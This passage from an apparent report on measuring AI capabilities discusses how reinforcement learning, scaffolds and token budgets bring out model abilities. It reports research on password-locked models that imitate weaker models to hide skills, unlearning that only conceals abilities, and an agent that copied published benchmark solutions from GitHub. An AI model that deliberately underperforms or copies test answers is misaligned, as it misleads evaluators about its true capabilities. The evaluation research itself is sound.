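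"Impossible" is too strong for some of these tasks. The paper notes that a model that fails all 128 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 2.3%. In the five-step example, the original model would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000, so someone with an automatic checker and a modest budget could have got the answer from the original weights. No finite number of failures can prove that an ability is absent, so whether a task is classed as impossible or rare depends on the number of attempts, k, that researchers choose.

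Models that improve at single steps also can't always combine them. *OMEGA* found that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five sub-problems. This helped a great deal if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but not at all if it had included only the separate parts. The models in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* were mostly general assistants that had probably been trained on plenty of multi-step working before the experiment, which may be why they could chain new operations without being shown how.

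Reinforcement learning seems both to bring out existing abilities and to add new ones. In ordinary runs on mathematics and code, most of the gain comes from making rare successes common. When training gives partial credit or uses tasks of increasing difficulty, it can also build skills that the original model would almost never have shown, mainly by extending or combining abilities it already had.

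### Abilities hidden behind a password

In all these experiments, researchers had to infer from behaviour what the original weights contained. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to do well on a task only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the good performance without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure how well the model did with the password.

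For programming, for example, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights to imitate Pythia-1B, a far smaller and weaker model, whenever the password was missing. They did the same for competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

On tasks that called for long answers, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information than a full solution does. Explanations of code mistakes improved quickly but never quite reached the level the password gave. When the researchers used solutions from a weaker model, many of which were wrong, performance often stayed far below the hidden level, however many solutions they added.

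Training on examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, often even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password. A model learning mathematics from scratch would be unlikely to improve so widely after training on only one area.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which can be used when nobody can write good solutions but a program can recognise them. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse on mathematics because the locked model, which was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

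*The Elicitation Game* repeated the test with both the original kind of lock and a stronger one. The stronger lock adapts circuit-breaking, a safety method that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen material. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability under both locks. Steering, in which a tester alters the model's internal activity as it runs, failed under both. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability hidden by the stronger lock. The paper recommends fine-tuning where possible and a combination of other methods otherwise.

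Steering does work in other settings. Balasubramanian and colleagues, whose method raised a base model's mathematics score without changing its weights, also used it to make a model reason step by step without being asked. Its score on a set of competition problems rose from 8.0% to 20.1%. They found larger gains where pretraining had already given the model more of the ability. A method can therefore bring out one ability and miss another that the model just as certainly has. If an evaluator has tried only prompting and steering, their failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

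Even the success of fine-tuning may not carry over fully to natural abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why a planted ability may be easier to recover:

- The lock may be little more than a simple rule, "do well if the password is present", which a few examples can overturn. A natural ability may depend on the context in more complicated ways.
- In most of the experiments the researchers had first trained the model to do the task well, so the good behaviour was close to the surface.
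- The weak model had learned to imitate the strong one, so even its poor answers were recognisable attempts that reinforcement learning could improve. A model with a natural hidden ability might never make such attempts.

One of their smaller experiments suggests how much the first point matters. They built tiny models to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of numbers. Some learned the task before the lock was added, while others were locked from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still only a small number. None of these experiments covers a model that deliberately resists being tested.

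### Suppressed and absent abilities

A password-locked model's suppressed ability remains in its weights, although ordinary prompts don't bring it out. When knowledge is dangerous, a developer would usually prefer that the model not have it at all. The developer can filter the material out of the pretraining data or try to remove the knowledge after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning.

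Unlearning and data filtering can produce the same low test score but leave different abilities in the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work finding that many unlearning methods only hide abilities, so a low score after unlearning is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A low score after filtering is better evidence if the filter caught the relevant material, because the model couldn't learn it directly. The model might still work some of it out from related material that the filter let through.

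The Manufactoria puzzles tested an ability the model lacked at first. Their language was new, so the model's pretraining data can't have contained any programs in it, much as if a perfect filter had removed them. But the model had general skills in programming and logic, and with enough training it developed the missing ability from them. Filtering can keep out specific knowledge, but it is much harder to keep out everything from which a model could learn that knowledge later.

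How a model improves with further training is therefore more informative than its initial low score. If an ability was suppressed, a few examples should restore it, and examples from one part of a subject should restore the other parts too, as happened with the password-locked models. If the ability was absent, improvement should depend much more on how much relevant material the training includes.

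### How little training counts as elicitation

Donoway and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement. Before a model trains on each example, they record how surprised it is by the correct answer, measured in bits. They then subtract how surprised the fully trained model is, on average, by new examples of the same kind. Adding up the differences gives the excess description length, an estimate of how much useful information the model absorbed:

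EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

Suppose two hypothetical models both start with a loss of 4 bits per answer and end with a loss of 1. The first reaches 1 bit after five examples, so it absorbs at most about 15 bits. The second improves steadily over 10,000 examples and absorbs about 15,000 bits. Their scores before and after training could be identical, but the first almost certainly had most of the ability already, unless the task was very simple. The paper develops the measure with proofs and toy models, and evaluators would still need to find out what values are typical for real abilities.

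In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) limited the information more directly by freezing a Qwen2.5 model with over 7 billion weights and letting reinforcement learning adjust only 13 numbers, which shifted the existing weights along fixed directions. Accuracy on GSM8K, the collection of school arithmetic problems, rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little to contain a course in arithmetic. When they fine-tuned the same 13 numbers on written solutions instead, the model reached only 83%.

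A workable rule is to call an ability elicited if the training supplied far less information than a similar model would need to learn it without the relevant pretraining. Evaluators can rarely train that comparison model, so they have to judge by whether the original model sometimes succeeds, how few examples or changed weights were enough, and whether the improvement spreads to material the training left out. By this rule, one worked solution elicited the password-locked model's programming skill, while the Manufactoria skill was mostly taught. With Sun and colleagues' default settings, training involved about 350,000 attempts in the 450 steps before the breakthrough alone.

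Many cases fall between adding an ability and bringing one out. The 13-number update was tiny, but the model made about 90,000 attempts at arithmetic problems to find it. Judged by the change in the weights, the ability was elicited, but someone who wanted to reproduce the result would still have to run the attempts. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case the training may partly have brought back memorised material. A model can also learn an entirely new simple rule from a single example, so needing little training does not show that the ability was already there. And when training raises the success rate on each step of a five-step task from 30% to 70%, it elicits the steps, but whether it also teaches the whole task depends on how rare success must be before the ability counts as absent.

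## What prompts, tools and scaffolds add

A developer can also improve an AI system without further training, by rewriting the prompt, adding a tool or building a better scaffold. These changes cost far less than a large training run, and many people besides the developer can make them.

### How an agent works through a task

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the bug report. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command that runs the program's tests. The scaffold finds the command in the reply, runs it and adds the output to the end of the prompt. Then it sends the whole prompt back, because the model retains no information between calls. In later replies, the model may propose opening the file that caused the error, changing it and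 running the tests again. The loop continues until the model submits its work or the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens.

Scaffolds differ in every part of this loop. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that researchers often use, gives the model a single tool, the command line. Claude Code adds separate tools for searching, reading and editing files. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every step came to about 800 tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 16,600 for Claude Code. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context window. When the record of a job outgrows the window, mini-SWE-agent stops, while Claude Code condenses the record and continues.

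Access to a command line seems to help a model more than anything added after it. Without one, a model cannot look at the data or test its code as it writes. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared two setups on past machine-learning competitions. In the first, the model received a description of the data and wrote a complete program, and the scaffold ran it and sent back any error message. In the second, the model could open files, run code and fix problems as it went. Both setups allowed six hours. Strong models did far better in the second, and no other addition tested made as much difference.

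Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added other parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. They used ProgramBench, a test in which an agent writes a program from scratch to match an existing one, which it can run to see how it behaves. With Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the parts had these effects:

- Tools for reading, writing and finding files raised the score by 4.6 points.
- Helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised it by 5.9 points.
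- A to-do list helped slightly.
- General helper agents for stages such as design and testing lowered the score.
- Condensing the record lowered it by 4.9 points, probably because the agent lost details it needed later.

With all the additions switched on, the score rose from 42.9 to 50.3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by a similar amount. The additions seem to have helped partly by changing how the agent spent its effort. On one task, the agent in the plain scaffold ran the original program 133 times, and its copy passed only 25% of the tests. With all the additions, it ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. On another task, the agent in the plain scaffold was too hasty, running the original only 3 times, and its copy passed 62% of the tests. With all the additions, it ran the original 45 times and its copy passed 75%.

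A scaffold with no intelligence of its own can still improve a strong model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. A model may be able to carry out every step of a procedure but not the whole procedure by itself, much as someone who can multiply single digits may need paper to multiply two long numbers. The scaffold stores the intermediate results and uses them to choose the next prompt.

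### Compute-equivalent gain

An enhancement that adds five points on one test may be a bigger improvement than one that adds ten on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If reaching a certain score takes training computation C with the enhancement and C′ without it, the gain is C′/C.

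Suppose a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, and a new prompt adds 7 points. Gaining those 7 points through training would take about 5 times as much computation (10^(7/10) ≈ 5), so the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of about 5.

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types. Besides prompts and scaffolds, they included some enhancements that change a model's weights through fine-tuning. The table gives one example of each type.

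| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as share of original training | Cost of each use, as multiple of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Examples that show step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores many possible solutions | over 10 on short programming exercises | none | 80 |
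| Choosing among solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Better training data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements reviewed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The gains were often limited to a narrow range of tasks. For example, Toolformer barely improved at translation, even though it had a translation tool.

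These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took scores from papers by the researchers who introduced each enhancement, who had reason to choose tests that favoured it. The figure for step-by-step reasoning compares versions of Google's PaLM, the largest of which had received too little training for its size. That made extra computation look less useful than it was, and estimates from other models were much lower. The unit also works badly for agents. Many agent tasks are impossible for a model without tools, however much training it has had, so there is no C′ to compare with. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for the organisation SaferAI to see how the gains grow over time, concluded that the data were insufficient without new experiments.

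### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that separated the effect of the developer's post-training from that of the tester's work on the scaffold. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a simple web server, repairing a faulty computer and answering research questions. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents had stopped improving.

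METR first kept a basic scaffold fixed and changed the version of GPT-4. The base model, straight from pretraining, succeeded on 5% of tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further post-training, succeeded on 30%. METR then kept that version and improved the scaffold with better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

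A scaffold can evidently hide a model's ability as well as bring it out. Two public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model: AutoGPT, a popular agent program of the time, and a version of ReAct, a simple design that METR later adopted.

In this METR experiment, post-training added about three times as much as scaffolds did, though later writers sometimes cite METR as evidence that scaffolds add a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which might have done better with more effort. METR also had limited access to GPT-4's weights and left several obvious techniques untried, so 38% was probably well short of the best possible result.

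### One model in several scaffolds

Companies have since put a great deal of work into coding products, but METR found in early 2026 that two of them did not give models significantly longer time horizons than the plain agents that evaluators build. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5. Triframe has copies of the model suggest several actions before each step, and other copies rate them. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time, and Codex beat Triframe 14.5% of the time.

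The products may have done worse because they ran without a user, whereas people mostly use them in conversation. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although no user was there to respond. In Claude Code, which encourages to-do lists for long jobs, Opus 4.5 once reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

Other researchers have reported much larger differences. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real problems from software projects. The paper also cites a leaderboard where one model's score varied by nearly 48 points between scaffolds.

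Liu and Han point out that most such comparisons run each combination only once. In an earlier study, ten runs of one unchanged agent differed by up to 6 points. They therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding product, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 software problems that would take a person more than an hour, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did running the same scaffold again. Switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they tested, solved 36 or 37 problems in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

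There were exceptions. On a larger set of problems, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard problems, but less than 2 points better on the larger set. An evaluator who tried only one scaffold could have substantially underestimated either model. With so few hard problems, the study could also easily have missed smaller effects.

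*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed effects from changing the scaffold on 642 repaired problems from SWE-bench Pro. Across three scaffolds, scores differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved over 95% of the problems in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could add little.

Internet access can also make a scaffold look better than it is. The solutions to many test problems are public, and an agent with a web connection may find them. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the code-hosting site GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those. Some of the gaps between scaffolds in other studies may therefore reflect access to the answers.

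Scaffolds often differ more in how many tokens they use than in how many tasks they solve. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points for the same model, while the tokens used per solved task differed about fortyfold, though the scaffolds didn't all count tokens in the same way. Under a fixed token budget, a wasteful scaffold can lower a model's score because the budget runs out before the model finishes.

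### Have the gains shrunk?

Developers now train models to use tools, so scaffolds have fewer weaknesses to compensate for. The gains from scaffolds on fixing software bugs have mostly shrunk. Hu and colleagues compared scores on a public leaderboard and found that OpenHands, an elaborate scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own tests, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest.

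Machine-learning competitions gave a similar result. Brilliantov and colleagues gave a model a command line, a few simple tools and 24 hours, and compared it with four published systems that organise the work more elaborately. With GLM 5.2, the simple agent earned a medal in 62.5% of competitions, against 47.1% for the best of the four. This may be because the model already did much of what the elaborate systems were built to enforce. In its records, it tried unusual techniques, reused its earlier code and concentrated on raising its score towards the end, all without being told to. With the smaller Gemma 4, one of the elaborate systems did slightly better than the simple agent.

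Stronger models can gain more from a scaffold than weaker ones do on larger and less familiar tasks. Hu and colleagues found that only the newest models reliably did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on ProgramBench. For Qwen3.7-Max the difference was 8.8 points, and Claude Code added 9.5. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that the choice of scaffold changed one model's score on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, by up to 28 points. The most capable model gained the most on the harder tasks, although Jason Starace, who ran the experiment, had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold.

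These results are compatible if scaffolds help most with tasks near the limit of a model's ability. A very weak model can't make use of a scaffold. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* also cites a test of three small models in which a minimal command-line scaffold sometimes did worse than a plain prompt. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a "scaffolding ceiling", beyond which no change to the scaffold can supply reasoning that the model lacks. A model that can already do the task, meanwhile, has little to gain. As models improve, the tasks on which scaffolds help should become harder, so gains on familiar tasks will tend to shrink even if scaffolds still help with other tasks.

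### New ability or early access?

Some people argue that scaffolds create capabilities that tests of models miss. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that much of the recent improvement in practical work came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's time horizons don't reflect it because METR doesn't test those products. METR replied in the comments that it had tested both. Its results are good evidence against a large hidden gain on self-contained tasks that an agent does alone, but much weaker evidence about work in which a person regularly checks and redirects the agent, which is how people mostly use these products.

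The opposing view is that scaffolds mostly give people early access to what the next model will do unaided. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique and is now a standard part of training. Leaderboard scores collected by Hu and colleagues show how quickly this can happen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 66.4% of problems in OpenHands, and Claude 4 Sonnet, released three months later, solved nearly as many (64.9%) in the plain mini-SWE-agent.

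Which view is right depends on what the scaffold supplies. Models will always need a computer to run code, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) argues that any task longer than the context window will always need some kind of scaffold. Detailed instructions and other aids that compensate for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary as models improve. But evaluators can provide a command line without an elaborate product, and for bug fixing, a simple loop that includes one now seems to bring out most of what strong models can do. The case for hidden ability is stronger for long, open-ended projects, where the better scaffolds still add several points and evaluators have run fewer comparisons.

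A scaffold matters for judging the current model even if the next model makes the scaffold redundant. Anyone who could run Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands had roughly the bug-fixing ability of its successor in a plain scaffold, but a test of the older model in mini-SWE-agent would have given a score of 52.8%.

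## How measured capability grows with inference compute

A model can do better in the same scaffold if it has more tokens to work with. In early 2024, the GPT-4 agents that METR tested did not improve beyond 500,000 tokens per attempt. Models released since late 2025 can keep making progress for tens of millions of tokens on some tasks, so a test with a low token limit may miss much of what they can do.

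### One long attempt or many short ones

An agent can spend extra tokens on one long attempt (serial scaling) or on several separate ones (parallel scaling). In serial scaling the model builds on its earlier work. It can run a program, read the error message, try another approach and check the result. In parallel scaling the model starts afresh each time and can't use anything it found in the other attempts.

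Separate attempts at a task help because a model's output varies between them. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20) is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. An attacker trying to log in to a server knows at once which attempt worked, but a patient given twenty different diagnoses doesn't know which to believe. Taking the most common answer is unlikely to help when the model is right only 5% of the time, because some wrong answer will often be more common.

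The calculation also assumes that the 5% success rate applies to the task in question. A model that solves each of 100 tasks 5% of the time averages 5%, and twenty attempts at each task would raise its score to about 64%. A model that always solves the same five tasks and never solves the rest also averages 5%, but twenty attempts would leave its score unchanged. Testers therefore can't work out from an average score alone how much repeated attempts would add.

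### Twelve models with much larger budgets

Most published tests give a model one token budget and report one score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study by researchers at UK AISI, examined how much such scores miss by giving models larger budgets and recording how their scores rose as they used more tokens. The study tested three of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models on five benchmarks. It also used UK AISI's existing results from two cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

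On the five main benchmarks, each model made five attempts at every task without feedback and five with it. Without feedback, the model was told only that the scaffold had saved its answer. With feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned if the task allowed partial credit. Either way, the model could submit another answer, up to 999 times, until it ran out of tokens or gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. An attempt with feedback also ended at the first fully correct answer. In the cyber tests, each model made five attempts per task and was always told whether it had succeeded.

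All the models in the main experiment used the same simple ReAct scaffold. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part, so the attempt could continue far beyond the context window. McFadyen and colleagues avoided tuning the scaffold to each benchmark, so their results are a conservative estimate of the capability that extra tokens can elicit.

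The table compares the largest budget tested with the most that published tests usually allow. The gains are averages over the six models, with and without feedback.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
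| TerminalBench (jobs for an agent with a command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro (problems from software projects) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because testers already use large budgets there, so most of the improvement from extra tokens comes before the usual limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual budget, even though that budget is tiny.

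The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because a single problem makes up a twelfth of the score and newer models may have seen some of the problems in training.

In cybersecurity, scores were often still rising at the largest token budgets. One test was a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. All ten models that attempted them were still improving at 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

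UK AISI had seen the same pattern in earlier experiments with Irregular, a security company. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Older models gained less, and many levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks. METR's GPT-4 agents may have stopped improving at 500,000 tokens for similar reasons, although METR's tasks were also fairly easy, which left less room for improvement.

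### Second tries and separate attempts

Some of the gain in these experiments came from letting models answer more than once. The success rate rose by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam between the first answer and the best later result. Gains on the other benchmarks fell between these two figures.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where second and later answers added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9 points when they weren't. Models often made many short guesses there, and a model that knows a guess is wrong can rule it out. Feedback made a smaller but clear difference on SWE-bench Pro and had no statistically clear effect on the other three benchmarks. Few real users could tell a model whether its answer is right, because someone who knew the right answer would have little reason to ask. But in programming, automatic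 tests can often show the agent whether its work is correct.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, using the same total number of tokens. Ten short attempts raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, and on HealthBench from 50% to 78%. These scores count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, so a user could match them only by picking out the right attempt. On FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, the difference was under 3 points. An agent needs many steps to make progress on those tasks, and if the tester divides the tokens among too many attempts, every attempt stops before it can finish. On SWE-bench Pro, ten attempts scored higher than one only when the total was at least 23 million tokens.

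Newer models gained less from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. Testing every model with many short attempts would therefore tend to put the newest ones at a disadvantage.

### What a rising curve leaves out

If a tester plots the success rate against the token budget, the result is a capability curve. For each attempt, McFadyen and colleagues noted how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The score at a budget of t tokens is then:

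score at t = attempts that succeeded within t tokens ÷ all attempts

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed within 5 million tokens and 53 within 10 million. Its measured success rate is then 50% or 53%, depending on the budget. The score is still rising by 3 points each time the budget doubles, or about 10 points for every tenfold increase, so 53% is a lower bound on the score with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as level if it was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase at the largest budget.

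A curve of this kind can't fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. Latent capability, as defined earlier, can't fall either, because it is the maximum over every budget up to B. Effective capability can fall as the budget grows, so a company could give its chatbot more time to think and get worse answers. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer from attempts without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

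A flat curve is better evidence of a limit than a single score is, but only for the configuration that produced it. The agent may have stopped improving because its summaries left out important details, or because the tester also limited its time or number of steps. Flawed test problems can also flatten the curve, as may have happened with SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues repaired many of its problems and then found models that could solve over 95% of them. If some of the original problems were impossible to solve as written, no amount of compute would have helped with those.

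#### Long tasks run out of tokens first

A fixed token budget lowers scores more on longer tasks. UK AISI compared how long 289 cyber and software tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve them. A task that takes a person a minute took an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task would take billions. The tokens needed grow roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that is twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens.

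Tasks that take humans longer tend to require more tokens from an agent. AISI found this relationship in both fields it examined, though it is loose, since human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty and some tasks depart widely from the trend. A limit of 2.5 million tokens may therefore be plenty for a ten-minute task but far too low for one that takes a day. If the tester doesn't distinguish running out of tokens from lacking the ability, the agent appears unable to handle long tasks when it may only have needed more tokens.

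Time horizons therefore depend heavily on the budget. On UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the 80% horizon of the leading models was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. If tokens had been the only limit, the token relationship suggests that 20 times the budget would have allowed tasks at least 20 times as long. The leading models' horizon grew only about sevenfold, so the agents must have failed many of the longer tasks for other reasons as well.

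#### Newer models gain more

The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, UK AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It later found that, for models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month trend were 60% steeper, the time horizon would double about every 2.9 months.

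The trend is steeper because newer models do more with the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues divided the progress between models into reach (the share of tasks a model solved in at least two attempts), reliability (how often it solved those tasks) and efficiency (how few tokens it needed). Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in the analysis and greater reliability on all but HealthBench, but efficiency improved on only four. Newer models have mostly learned to carry long tasks through to success, rather than to do the same work with fewer tokens.

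This makes tests with small token budgets more misleading over time. An old model that stops making progress after 500,000 tokens gets nearly its best score on a small budget, while a newer model may complete only a small part of what it could with more tokens. However, the averages hide that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### Compute extrapolation

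In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) argues that some recent models show "compute extrapolation", meaning that they keep improving well beyond the number of tokens they used on each task during training. If so, developers can't use that number, which they know roughly, to determine how large a token budget a test of these models needs.

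Suppose a model trains on tasks that use up to 100,000 tokens each. Without compute extrapolation, it would improve as its token budget rose to 100,000 and stop improving beyond that. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were like this. With compute extrapolation, the model might keep improving at a million tokens, or a billion, even though it had hardly ever worked for that long in training.

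Tillman sets the reference point, N, at the 99th percentile of training compute, meaning that 99% of the compute goes to tasks that use no more than N each. Suppose a training run has two million tasks of 100,000 tokens each and one task of a billion tokens. The billion-token task accounts for only about 0.5% of the total compute, so N is 100,000 tokens. If N were the length of the longest task, no test below a billion tokens would count as extrapolation, even though the model can't have learned much about long work from that one task.

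Tillman describes how well a model extrapolates with two numbers:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model with an N of 100,000 tokens improves until it has used 2 million, its ceiling is 20. Tillman suspects that in many cases the ceiling is extremely high or doesn't exist.
- The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend would predict. If f(C) is the performance that the trend up to N predicts for compute C, the slope is the number p for which f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)] equals the actual performance at C.

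For example, suppose a model's score rises by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens and reaches 40% at N tokens. The trend predicts 60% at 100 times N. If the model scores 50%, it has made half the predicted gain, so p is 0.5. A p of 1 would mean that the model keeps improving at the same rate beyond its training range, and a p of 0 would mean that it stops improving.

UK AISI's results fit Tillman's account but don't prove it. Tillman dates the change to the past year, which roughly matches UK AISI's finding that in November 2025 models began to make good use of much larger token budgets on cyber tasks. But outsiders don't know N for these models. Developers may have started to train on much longer tasks, in which case a model that improves up to 50 million tokens might still be within its training range.

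The two explanations have different consequences for tests before release. If a model doesn't extrapolate, the developer can test up to N and be fairly confident that a customer or a thief couldn't get much more out of it with a longer attempt. The training records would also contain many examples of the model working at that length. If it does extrapolate, its best performance may lie at a budget nobody has ever given it. The evaluator has to run many tasks several times each before the release date, while someone with the finished model can spend a large budget on a single task. This is part of why Tillman expects compute extrapolation to make tests for dangerous capabilities much harder.

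An evaluator might instead try to predict the high-budget score from runs with smaller budgets. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a rise of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued to a billion tokens, the model would reach about 53%, but if the curve levelled off at 100 million, it would stop at about 35%. The evaluator can't tell from the two smaller runs which will happen. AISI is working on better forecasts, and on a "minimum informative budget" for each test, large enough to show that a model has stopped solving new tasks.

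### Work that is hard to check

More tokens help most when an agent can tell whether it is getting closer to a solution. An agent writing software can run the program, and one attacking a server can see whether it got in. An agent giving medical advice in a test can't examine a patient or learn from the results of its advice, which may be why extra tokens improved HealthBench scores so little. McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible reasons, such as a scaffold poorly suited to the task or an automatic grader that can't detect further improvement.

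Models can benefit from a larger inference budget even without outside feedback. On FrontierMath, they gained about as much from the larger budget when they weren't told whether their answers were right as when they were, perhaps because they could check their calculations with code. On Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools, they still gained about 8 points without feedback, so a model can sometimes find its own mistakes just by working through a problem again.

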